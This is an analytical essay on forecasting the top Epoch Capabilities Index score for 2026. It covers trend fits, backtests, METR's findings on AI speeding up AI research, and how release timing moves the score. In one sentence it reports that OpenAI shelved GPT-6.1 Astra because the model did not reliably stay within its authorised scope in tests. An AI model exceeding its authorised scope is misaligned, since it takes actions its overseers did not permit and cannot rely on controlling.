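The data span only three and a half years, enough for three separate twelve-month windows. Computing a yearly gain for every day from 14 March 2024 to 1 September 2026 gives about 900 values, ranging from 0.3 to 20.0 points. These windows overlap and reuse the same releases in different combinations, so a histogram of the values makes the base rate look better supported than it is.

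If monthly gains are independent and each has variance v, a yearly gain has variance 12v. The gains over two one-year windows that share m months then have a covariance of m × v, so their correlation is m/12. Calendar 2025 and the year ending August 2025 share eight months, which gives a correlation of 0.67. Windows that end a week apart have a correlation of about 0.98. Real gains come in a few large steps, and a single step can account for most of the gain in both windows. For example, o1-mini and o1 contributed 77% of the gain for calendar 2024 and 63% of the gain for the year to August 2025.

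Overlapping windows still help show how much the yearly gain depends on the end date. Among windows that start on or after o1-mini's release and end by 1 September 2026, the yearly gain ranged from 11.5 to 18.4 points. That range gives some indication of how uneven the releases were, but it can't show how much the pace might change from one year to the next.

For a study of trends, Epoch AI extended an earlier edition of the index back to December 2021. In that edition, the top score was 109.0 at the end of 2021 (Google's GLaM), 118.6 at the end of 2022 (GPT-3.5) and 125.8 at the end of 2023 (GPT-4). It rose 9.6 points in 2022 and 7.2 in 2023. These figures are imprecise, since the 90% interval for GPT-3.5's score runs from 104 to 122, which is wider than either gain.

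Measurement error affects the newer gains too. GPT-4's interval in the September table is 120.8 to 130.1. If its error is independent of o1's, the true gain for 2024 could be from about 12 to 21 points. The same rough calculation for 2025 gives about 10 to 15 points. Forecasters of the published score can mostly ignore this error, but any claim that 2024 was a faster year than 2025 has to account for it.

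### The slopes and the break of 2024

A line fitted through all the records uses more of the data than a yearly gain does, and a single release just inside or outside the one-year window affects it less. Forecasters can also use its slope to test whether the early gains still belong in the base rate. If the pace changed for good in 2024, the 3.8-point gain in the year to August 2024 is weak evidence about gains since then.

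Epoch AI ran this test on the extended edition, which covered 149 models up to December 2025, 17 of them records. It fitted a line with one bend:

y(t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here y is the fitted ECI score on date t, and τ is the breakpoint, the date when the line's slope changes from b to b + c without a jump. Epoch tried 5,000 candidate dates, leaving out the first and last tenth of the period. For each date it fitted a, b and c to the records by least squares, then kept the date with the smallest total squared error. That date was 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85, which Epoch describes as a 90% acceleration.

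A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a fair comparison has to penalise the additional parameters. Epoch used two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, on which lower values are better. The bent line scored 43.6 on AIC and the straight line 48.8. On BIC, which penalises complexity more heavily here, they scored 47.0 and 50.4. By the usual conversion, exp(difference ÷ 2), these differences favour the bent line by about 13 to 1 on AIC and between 5 and 6 to 1 on BIC.

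These odds are decent but not overwhelming for 17 data points. Epoch also drew 2,000 random samples from the records, with replacement, and repeated the comparison. The bent line scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC. The 90% intervals from resampling were 6 to 11 points a year for the early slope, 13 to 18 for the later one and 1.3 to 3.1 for their ratio. The interval for the breakpoint was 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024.

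The evidence that there was an acceleration is much stronger than the evidence for when it began. Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models, which OpenAI and others trained to work through a problem at length before answering. But the interval for the date ends before 12 September 2024, when o1-mini became the first reasoning model to set a record. One likely reason is that the two parts of the line have to meet. A connected line can't jump by 6.6 points in a day, so it has to steepen earlier to reach o1-mini's level in time.

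The dating of one model may also have contributed. The extended edition lists Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.32 and a release date of 24 May 2024, making it a record, 4 points above GPT-4o. The September 2026 table lists a May version at 127.17 and a 24 September version at 132.69. If the score of 132.32 belonged to the September version, the extended edition placed four points of progress in spring that came in autumn. This would tend to shift the estimated break earlier, to the spring.

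#### Two lines instead of one bend

In its later analysis of September 2026, Epoch AI dropped the requirement that the lines meet, and fitted one line to the records among reasoning models and another to the records among all other models. It counted every model up to and including GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, as non-reasoning except for seven on a list, and every model after that date as reasoning. This method separates the acceleration into a jump and a steeper slope. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other on the day o1-mini came out, and it rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the other line.

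Half of the ten records behind the figure of 6 points a year date from after o1-mini and were records only among non-reasoning models, including GPT-4.5 at 137.63. The figure therefore doesn't measure how fast the overall frontier moved before reasoning models. That frontier rose by 3.8 points from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about 3 points a year. The earlier figure of 8.3 is higher because it includes the 15-month climb from Google DeepMind's Gopher, at 104, to GPT-4. "The pace before reasoning models" could thus mean 3, 6 or 8 points a year, depending on which models are in the fit. The faster slope varies only between 14 and 15 points a year.

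Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible shapes for the trend, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. To imitate forecasting, Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on later AI models, then added one more data point to the early set and repeated the process. It ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. It also left out single data points to check whether a different curve would then rank first.

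Separating reasoning models from other models worked best across the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index that Epoch built from mathematics tests. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. However, several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. If a one-time change of pace explains the data, yearly gains should stay near 14 points, but if the curve is still bending upwards, they should keep growing. The records up to spring 2026 were not enough to tell which is right.

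The split also has an advantage from hindsight that the error measurements don't fully remove. Epoch chose the two categories after it was clear that reasoning models had done well. An analyst in June 2024 would have had no reason to divide models this way, and a forecaster today can't know whether another new type of model will require a third category.

#### How general the acceleration is

A critic on the forum LessWrong had a more basic objection. In *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, the critic thought the ECI, whose oldest record holder is GPT-4, was too short to confirm the change in METR's time horizon trend. The critic had repeatedly deleted a random fifth of METR's data points and found that a bent line clearly fitted the time horizon better than a straight one.

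Epoch's extended edition partly addresses the objection by adding four record holders from before GPT-4. But there are still only six records before the breakpoint, and the oldest have very wide intervals. Epoch AI advises caution with point estimates from before 2023. Refitting with the additional data left the ranking of models almost unchanged, so adding the old models at least did not distort the rest of the scale.

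METR's time horizon offers some support because it also accelerated, though its break came in October 2024 and the ECI's came in April of that year. But the two measures have much in common. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Progress on skills that are harder to check may not have accelerated.

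A single straight line fitted the scores best on only one of Epoch's four measures, WeirdML. This test gives a model no outside tools and five attempts to submit working code, a setting that recent training has not focused on. The evidence here is also limited, because only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models.

The gains of 2025 and 2026 were both well above any plausible estimate of the earlier pace. The 3.8-point gain in the year to August 2024 therefore deserves little weight in a base rate for forecasting the published score, which leaves only about two years of relevant data.

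### The scores of November 2026

Epoch described the November scores as above the pre-Astra trend. It was most likely comparing them with the trend line for reasoning models, whose last data point is Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. That line was fitted without GPT-6 Astra or later models, so it shows where the frontier would have gone at the earlier pace.

Epoch AI extended the line to the start of 2027 and gave a 90% interval for the next record on each date. The table compares this forecast with the scores of the three later models. Values for dates Epoch does not list are interpolated.

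| Model | Score | Trend line on that date | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 165.3 | 162.0–170.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 167.9 | 164.4–174.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 174 | 168.2 | 164.7–174.3 |

GPT-6 Astra was well within the interval. Its gain of about 4.5 points looks large partly because the frontier had not moved for 12 weeks. By 31 August the line had reached 165.2, while the frontier score was still 162.48. GPT-6 Astra closed that gap and scored 1.7 points above the line.

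The November models depart more clearly from the line. Both scored about 6 points above it, at the upper edge of the interval. At 14 points a year, the line would not reach 174 until mid-April 2027, so the top score got there about five months early. The average gain from o1-mini's score to the latest record rose from 14.9 points a year as of June 2026 to 17.3 as of November.

These scores are above the old trend line, but that doesn't establish that the slope has changed. Even if the old trend continues, about one score in twenty should land at or above the top of a 90% interval. The line also comes from the September edition, while the scores come from later posts. Claude Opus 5's score rose about 2.6 points between July and September with no change to the model. If the September edition's scores have since risen by a similar amount, the whole line would move up, and 174 would be comfortably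 inside the interval.

The launches of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are also weaker evidence than two independent surprises would be, because rival companies often release models close together, and a shared advance or a change in the index would raise both scores. But individual tests also showed a large improvement. On FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% and its predecessor 56.3%, according to Hindustan Times. Re-estimation of the index is therefore unlikely to explain the whole 7-point step.

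Because the two scores are given as whole numbers, GPT-6.2 Astra could be up to a point ahead of or behind Claude Fable 5.2. If the top score is taken as 174, it rose more in 2026 by mid-November than in all of 2024 or all of 2025, and about 60% of the 2026 gain came after the end of August.

### Anthropic's own version of the index

Anthropic maintains a separate version of the ECI, which METR used in an assessment dated 5 November 2026 of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. Anthropic's version provides a second measurement of the trend, but its values don't belong in the table of records.

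METR's figure for the benchmark trend is higher than the one in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which reports the company's own tests of that model. Globaia attributes the difference mainly to newer models in METR's figure that Anthropic had not released. The frontier score counts only released models, so a model might lead Anthropic's index for months but be released after the resolution date, or never.

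The scale also differs, because using a different set of results changes the estimated difficulty of the tests and so the gaps between models' scores. Even if GPT-5 scored 150 on two versions, a model that scored 170 on one could score 165 or 175 on the other. Epoch and Anthropic scores therefore can't be subtracted from each other, and Anthropic's slope in points a year can't be directly compared with Epoch's 14.

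Ratios are safer, since they don't depend on the size of a point. A doubling at Anthropic is close to Epoch's ratio of 1.85, but Epoch compared the whole industry before and after April 2024, while METR assessed one company in October 2026. A single company's best score can also rise quickly while it catches up with a rival, even if the overall frontier isn't accelerating. Outsiders have limited means of checking the doubling, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

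## How past gains become a forecast

A forecast based on past gains requires choosing a starting value, a rate of progress and a spread around the result. The calculations below are made as of 31 December 2025 and use only models released by then. The scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 table, so they reflect re-estimation done in 2026.

### Five methods

In the formulas, t is the date of the forecast, T is the resolution date and F is the frontier score, with time in years. The simplest method assumes no change:

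forecast = F(t)

The no-change forecast assumes the current record will stand, so it gives 155.1 for 31 December 2026. The record can fall only if scores are re-estimated, which makes this forecast a useful floor. It is a poor estimate, though, because it would have been too low by 16.5 points in 2024 and 12.4 in 2025.

The next method adds the average yearly gain, g:

forecast = F(t) + g × (T − t)

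The gains of 2024 and 2025 average 14.4 points, which gives a forecast of 169.5. This average depends only on the first and last values, since it is half the rise from GPT-4's 126.19 to GPT-5.2 Pro's 155.07. An unusually strong model in the last weeks of the year would therefore raise both the forecast's starting value and its rate.

A fitted line uses every record:

forecast = a + b × T

Least squares gives the intercept a and the slope b. A line fitted to the nine records from o1-mini to GPT-5.2 Pro rises by 13.1 points a year and reaches 168.0 on the resolution date. With so few points, the choice of first record affects the result a good deal. Without o1-mini, the slope falls to 11.8 and the forecast to 166.3.

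A line with a break handles the older records without letting them drag the slope down. Only the slope after the break, b + c, matters for the year ahead:

forecast = F(t) + (b + c) × (T − t)

Epoch AI's figure of 15.5 points a year, based on data up to December 2025, gives a forecast of 170.6. The method requires four fitted values instead of two, and it still assumes that the trend won't break again during the forecast year.

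The last method simulates the year's records one by one:

forecast = F(t) + S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N

N is the number of records in the year, and each S is the size of one step. There were 13 records in 2024 and 2025, or 6.5 a year. A program can draw N from a Poisson distribution with that average, the usual model for events that occur independently at a constant rate. It then draws N step sizes from the 13 past ones, adds them to 155.07, and repeats this thousands of times.

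The average simulated gain is 6.5 × 2.22, or 14.4 points, the same as in the second method. The variance is the yearly number of records times the average squared step, 6.5 × 8.66, or 56.3, so the standard deviation is 7.5 points. Occasional large steps give the distribution a long upper tail. The median simulated score is about 168.7, and 90% of the scores fall between roughly 159 and 183.

The simulation's weakness is that it draws the number of steps and their sizes separately, even though records that come in quick succession tend to be small. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 and GPT-6 Astra, released about two days later, 166. Together they made two modest steps, whereas GPT-6 Astra alone would have made a single larger one. The simulation therefore produces too many years with many large steps, and too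 many with a few small ones.

| Method | Input | Forecast for 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | last record | 155.1 |
| Last record plus average gain | gains of 2024 and 2025 | 169.5 |
| Fitted line | nine records since o1-mini | 168.0 |
| Line with a break | later slope, added to last record | 170.6 |
| Simulation | 13 steps of 2024 and 2025 | 168.7 (median) |

The four methods that allow for progress agree to within 3 points. Because they all use largely the same records, their agreement supports the forecast less than it seems to.

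### From a central value to probabilities

A forecaster can treat the choice of method as a choice of slope. If progress fell back to the pace of models without reasoning, it would add 6 points to the starting value of 155, for a central value of 161. The slope of the reasoning line adds 14, for a central value of 169, and the slope after the 2024 break adds about 15, for a central value of 170. The 14 comes from a fit that includes four records from 2026, but given the 13.1 above, it would have been a reasonable estimate at the time.

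The spread can come from the errors of a simple rule in earlier years. Suppose a forecaster had always expected next year's gain to equal this year's. The gains were 9.6 points in 2022, 7.2 in 2023, 16.5 in 2024 and 12.4 in 2025, so the rule would have been 2.4 points too high for 2023, 9.3 too low for 2024 and 4.1 too high for 2025. The root mean square of these errors is 6.0 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution around the central value m, the probability that the top score reaches x is

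P(F ≥ x) = 1 − Φ((x − m) / 6)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Slope | Central value | 165 or more | 170 or more | 175 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 161 | 25% | 7% | 1% |
| 14 | 169 | 75% | 43% | 16% |
| 15 | 170 | 80% | 50% | 20% |

At the end of 2025 there was little reason to expect a return to 6 points a year, since the faster pace had lasted for more than a year. Giving that slope a weight of 10% and the other two 45% each produces a 72% chance of reaching 165, 43% for 170 and 16% for 175. The simulation gives about 70%, 43% and 22% for the same scores.

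The probability of reaching the highest threshold, 175, is the most sensitive to the method. Three errors are very few for estimating a spread. Using a distribution with fatter tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) raises the probability from 16% to 20% for a slope of 14. In the simulation, most of the chance of reaching 175 depends on whether steps like o1-mini and o1 can happen again. Drawing only from the seven steps of 2025 lowers the probability from 22% to about 9%.

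The frontier score had reached about 174 by mid-November 2026, 5 points above the central value of 169. An error of that size is common when the standard deviation is 6.

### Starting from the last record or from the line

On 31 December 2025 the line through the nine records stood at 154.9, almost exactly at the last record, so it made no difference which of the two a forecaster started from. At other times the gap can be several points. One formula covers both choices:

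forecast = a + b × T + ρ × (F(t) − a − b × t)

The bracket is the gap between the current record and the line. The forecast follows the line if ρ = 0, and starts from the record if ρ = 1, because the whole gap then persists. The right value of ρ depends on why the record is off the line. If a company releases a model a month early, it brings forward progress that would have come anyway, so the gap should close. A new training method can raise the frontier permanently, in which case the gap should persist.

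Gaps between the top score and the trend have sometimes closed and sometimes lasted. At the start of 2025, o1 stood about 1 point above Epoch's later trend line, and by the end of March the line had risen to meet its score. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra closed a gap of 2.7 points below the line. But o1-mini's jump in September 2024 never reversed, and a forecast that the top score would return to the older trend would have been much too low.

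The choice of method now affects the forecast for 2027. If the top score is still 174 at the end of 2026, adding 14 points gives 188 for the end of 2027. Extending Epoch's line by another year gives only 184.

Reading the top score off a trend line also tends to overestimate it slightly, because the line runs through scores on the days when models set records, and on any given day the record is usually some weeks old. At 14 points a year, each week since the last record adds about 0.27 points to the overestimate.

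### Why a line through the records looks too certain

Standard regression formulas produce a very narrow forecast from the nine-record line. The scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of only 1.1 points. Including error in the slope and intercept raises the standard error to 1.9 points for a prediction for 31 December 2026, which gives a 90% interval of 164.4 to 171.7. The probability of a score of 175 or higher would be less than 1%. The actual score was above the interval by mid-November, and would still be slightly above it after subtracting 2 points for re-estimation.

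Part of the problem is that the fit includes only models that set a record. A sequence that can only rise will lie fairly close to some rising line, even if the size of each step is largely luck. The formulas also treat deviations from the line as independent, but each record has to exceed the previous one. If o1 had scored 3 points higher, later models would have needed higher scores to count as records.

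The simulation models the same history as an accumulation of separate steps and gives a standard deviation of 7.5 points, about four times the regression's 1.9. The true value is probably between the two, because the regression assumes that the frontier always returns to one fixed line, while the simulation assumes no tendency to return. The past errors of 6 points suggest that the standard deviation for a one-year forecast should be closer to the simulation's.

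Epoch's own interval is wider than the simple regression's because it includes uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI refits the line to 500 alternative sets of plausible ECI scores and averages the resulting distributions:

P(score ≤ x) = (1/500) × Σ G_d((x − a_d − b_d × t) / s_d)

For each set d, a_d and b_d are the intercept and slope, s_d is the scatter around the line, and G_d is the cumulative t distribution. For a new record on 31 December 2026, the formula gives a central value of 169.9 and a 90% interval of 166.2 to 176.3. It leaves out the error in each line that comes from having only 13 records. The textbook correction would widen each distribution by about a quarter on that date, but no correction of this kind accounts for a change in the trend.

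### Tests on past data

A backtest shows how well a forecasting method would have done in the past. The analyst hides all data after some date, makes the forecast and compares it with what followed.

Ho and colleagues first fitted a straight line to all their frontier models. It rose by 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points a year (11 to 16). They then refitted the line using only data up to the start of September 2024. The new line was below the following year's scores, by a margin they call slight.

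The miss is much larger for a forecaster who has only the ECI records from GPT-4 onwards. A line through the five records available at the end of August 2024 rises by 2.3 points a year and reaches 131 a year later. The actual top score at the end of August 2025 was 150. Using the longer history behind Epoch's earlier slope of 8.3 points a year would have raised the forecast to about 138, still 12 points short. Ho and colleagues chose August 2024 as a worst case because it was just before the first reasoning models. The example is still a fair warning, since nothing in the earlier scores indicated that a forecast made then would miss by so much.

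Ho and colleagues tested whether a forecaster could notice such a change quickly, using artificial data in which progress doubled in speed on a known date. Their program fitted a line with one break and reported an acceleration if the later slope was at least a set multiple of the earlier one. With moderate noise, it detected the acceleration within two to three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none, and in as many as 54% under some conditions. In the real data, it found a break in April 2024, after which the slope was 1.95 times as steep, just under the researchers' threshold of 2.

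That false-alarm rate is another reason to give a faster slope more weight after the November 2026 scores, but not to treat the new pace as settled.

Epoch AI's comparison of eight trend shapes measured forecast errors up to 12 months ahead. The ECI tests began with data up to June 2024 and ended with the models of spring 2026. That leaves less than two years in which to judge one-year forecasts, so most of them cover overlapping periods. Epoch reached the same broad conclusions on four versions of the data, including one that interpolated between records so that frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

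#### Predicting tests through a general score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, asked whether a general measure of capability helps to predict individual tests. Their most successful methods work in two steps. A straight line predicts the general measure z from the release date x, and an S-shaped curve converts it into a benchmark score y:

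z = c × x + d

y = σ(e × z + f)

They tried two options for the general measure. One was PC-1, the main component of a set of benchmark scores, which is closely related to the ECI. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They also tried skipping the first step, and tried replacing the release date with training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model).

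The backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups. For each group after the first, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups and tested it on that group. They counted errors only for models at the frontier. The table gives the root mean square error, where 0.1 means 10 percentage points on a benchmark.

| General measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from release date |
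|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Forecasting a general capability measure first, and then using it to predict benchmark scores, cut the error of forecasts based directly on dates by about a quarter to a third. This supports using a composite index for extrapolation, although few frontier models were available for testing. The best method's error was 8 percentage points, which equals a little over 3 ECI points near the middle of the scale on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1. Some test windows covered only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer forecasts. An error of 3 points over a few months fits well with an error of 6 points over a year.

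The actual forecasts were based on release dates and Elo ratings, because few companies still disclose training compute and Elo ratings were available for more models. One forecast was for models with a simple scaffold, and another was for models with the best publicly known scaffolds.

| Benchmark, January 2026 | Simple scaffold | Best scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 54% | 87% |
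| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, expert = 1) | 0.73 | no forecast |

Anthropic reported a SWE-bench Verified score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the higher forecast was probably about 6 percentage points too high. Pimpale and colleagues had expected any error to be an underestimate, because their data contained few reasoning models. They were much less certain about dates. They expected SWE-bench Verified to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The interval for reaching the expert level on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

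### Reasons to depart from the trend

A slope fitted to past record scores already reflects the growth in compute, spending and AI assistance over those years. Adjusting the forecast for one of these drivers is justified only if it is about to grow faster or slower than before. For a one-year forecast, the change must also come early enough to affect models released before the resolution date.

#### Compute and supply

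Ho and colleagues give a way to estimate what a change in compute would do. They model capability C as

C = k × ln(compute) + b

where k measures the benefit of more compute and b rises as training methods improve. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, k averages 0.168. By that figure, ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units, or about 9 ECI points. Better methods alone add about 0.3 units a year, or 7 points.

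Compute would then account for the rest of the yearly gain, about 6 points. Pimpale and colleagues cite an older estimate that training compute doubles every nine months, which implies a gain from compute of about 4 points. If growth in compute halved for the whole year, the yearly gain would therefore fall by 2 to 3 points. This estimate is very rough because better methods could contribute from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

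Supply could tighten if, for example, chips, power or training data run short. Part of the recent speed of progress may also be temporary. Reinforcement learning at first used a small share of training compute, so developers could increase that compute many times over. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, it can't grow much faster than total compute.

METR's study of Anthropic found no sign of major limits on algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This is some evidence against an imminent slowdown, but METR has little confidence in the conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. A forecaster could reasonably subtract a point to allow for such limits, but subtracting five would be hard to justify.

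#### AI doing AI research

If AI systems speed up the work of improving AI, the slope should rise. The most direct evidence comes from a METR study. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but considered that share very uncertain.

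The industry-wide figure is more relevant to the top ECI score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when the data include models from all developers. Multiplying the slope of 14 by 1.4 gives a yearly gain of 19.6 points and a top score of 174.6, very close to the November value. A ratio of 1.9 would have given 181.6. The match at 1.4 is encouraging, but it is not independent confirmation, because both figures are based partly on the same models and METR's was not available until November.

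There are several reasons not to apply the full ratio to another year:

- Growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio.
- METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the data.
- METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

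The forecast also depends on whether the acceleration was a single jump or a lasting change. Either would raise the starting value for next year, but only a lasting acceleration would raise the slope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Since the ECI question counts only released models, forecasters have to work mostly with public scores, which don't settle whether the acceleration will last.

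Employees' own estimates are a poor guide to the size of the effect. In informal polls at Anthropic, users of its best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In May, it had raised similar objections to the small sample and framing of an earlier Anthropic survey (METR, 2026).

Even an accurate figure for individual tasks would not apply to the whole company. The discussion of an essay by Kwa, a researcher at METR, includes a simple reason. If half of a project's time goes to non-coding work that AI can't shorten or replace, even instantaneous coding would at most double the output. Making coding eight times as fast would make the project about 1.8 times as fast, since 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8.

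#### Revenue

The AI Futures Project has linked the ECI to the annual revenue of the leading AI company. In its data, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Turned around, the relationship gives a forecast:

ECI gain = 15 × log₁₀(revenue growth factor)

Tenfold annual revenue growth corresponds to 15 points. The project assumes that revenue is currently growing five- to sevenfold a year, which corresponds to 10 to 13 points.

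The case for using revenue is that customers pay for capabilities they find useful, and their money buys the compute for the next models. But the formula does poorly on past years. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the combined revenue growth of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini.

| Year | Revenue growth | ECI gain implied | Actual ECI gain |
|---|---|---|---|
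| 2024 | 3.2 times | 7.6 | 16.5 |
| 2025 | 4.7 times | 10.1 | 12.4 |
| 2026 | 8 times (annualised, part of the year) | 13.5 | 18.9 (to mid-November) |

The implied gain is too low every year, and it rises from 2024 to 2025 while the actual gain falls. Part of the mismatch comes from using combined revenue in a formula fitted to the leading company. Revenue also depends on prices, marketing and how much compute a company reserves for its customers, and it can lag behind capability. Benchmark tasks don't closely match paid work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Revenue may help with forecasts over many years, but it adds little to a forecast of next year's top score.

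#### Deliberate slowdowns

Companies can also choose to slow down. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. The top score still rose by about 7 points in the two months after the call. The models behind that rise were probably well advanced by the time of the call, so it is weak evidence of what a sustained slowdown would do in 2027.

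The effect of a halt in model releases on the year-end score depends heavily on when it begins. If companies had released no new models after 12 September, the top score would have stayed at about 167, and the gain for 2026 would have been 12 points instead of 19. A halt that began in late November would not have changed the final score of 174. In December 2025, a forecaster who saw a 10% chance of a halt that would lower the score by 7 points should have lowered the average forecast by only 0.7 points. The risk of such a halt affects the lower tail of the forecast more than its centre. Even if research continued, delaying the release of a finished model until January would be enough to lower the year-end score.

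## How release timing decides the score on a fixed date

A model counts towards the frontier score only once its developer has released it and Epoch has published its score, which may be months after training ended. A delay at any point after training can move a record into the next year, and in December a delay of a few weeks is enough.

### From a finished model to a counted score

The first delay occurs inside the company, before a model is released. thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic was already using a further model internally when it launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Outsiders rarely know how long such a model will stay private.

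OpenAI's o3 shows how much this wait can change the yearly gains. Epoch AI dates the model's first publication to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, so its score of 147.06 counts toward 2025. If OpenAI had released an equally capable version in December, the gain would have been 20.9 points for 2024 and 8.0 for 2025, instead of 16.5 and 12.4.

Safety review can delay a release or stop it. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. The decision may have lowered the top score on 31 October, but it probably did not change the year-end score.

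A company can also release a model only to selected customers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cyber defenders and software infrastructure providers. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) lists it at 159.2 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the highest score among ten models. Epoch AI's September table does not include it.

Epoch's scale differs from Anthropic's, but we can estimate Mythos Preview's ECI score from a later model. Anthropic described Mythos 5, released in June, as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.48 on the ECI. If Mythos Preview was within two points of that, it was at least 1.9 points above the official record in early April, GPT-5.4 Pro's 158.55. In that case, the published record was about two months behind the best model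 that anyone outside Anthropic could use.

Evaluators sometimes get access to a model before the public does. Epoch's data include test runs of GPT-5.5 Pro labelled as pre-release, and Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 before its launch. Early access can reduce the evaluation lag to almost nothing, but the developer may still change the model before release. METR tested an early version of the model behind Fable 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

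Access can also come with conditions that an evaluator won't accept. Anthropic required all users of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, declined to run its verified tests on those terms because Anthropic would have held a copy of its secret questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch.

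Each missing result makes it harder to reach Epoch's minimum of four usable scores. Gemma 4 31B, a small model from Google DeepMind, came out on 2 April 2026 and still had no ECI score in a table that included models from mid-June, though it had one by September. Evaluators have more reason to hurry with a flagship, but even then they may first test it at a cheaper, lower-effort setting. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the AA Index at its maximum effort, but one setting lower it only ties with its rivals at 62, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

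The last step is publishing the score. Epoch had probably not yet scored GPT-5.2 Pro a week after its release in December 2025. Manifold listed the top score as 154 at that point, which matches Gemini 3 Pro's 153.99 in an edition of the index from around that time. With a similar lag in 2026, the judge would have to decide whether to count a model released in the last week of December.

### The calendar of 2026

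The table lists the launches and interruptions that mattered most for the top ECI score in the second half of the year.

| Date (2026) | Event | Top ECI score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| about 12–30 June | Claude Fable 5 is unavailable | 162.5 |
| 8–16 July | Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6, Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 come out | 162.5 |
| 24 July | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 | 162.5 |
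| 1 September | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 |
| 3 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra | 166 or 167 |
| 28 September | Press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | 166 or 167, unless Gemini 4 Argon raised it in October |
| 9 November | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |
| 10–18 November | Google, Alibaba and OpenAI launch six models | 174 |

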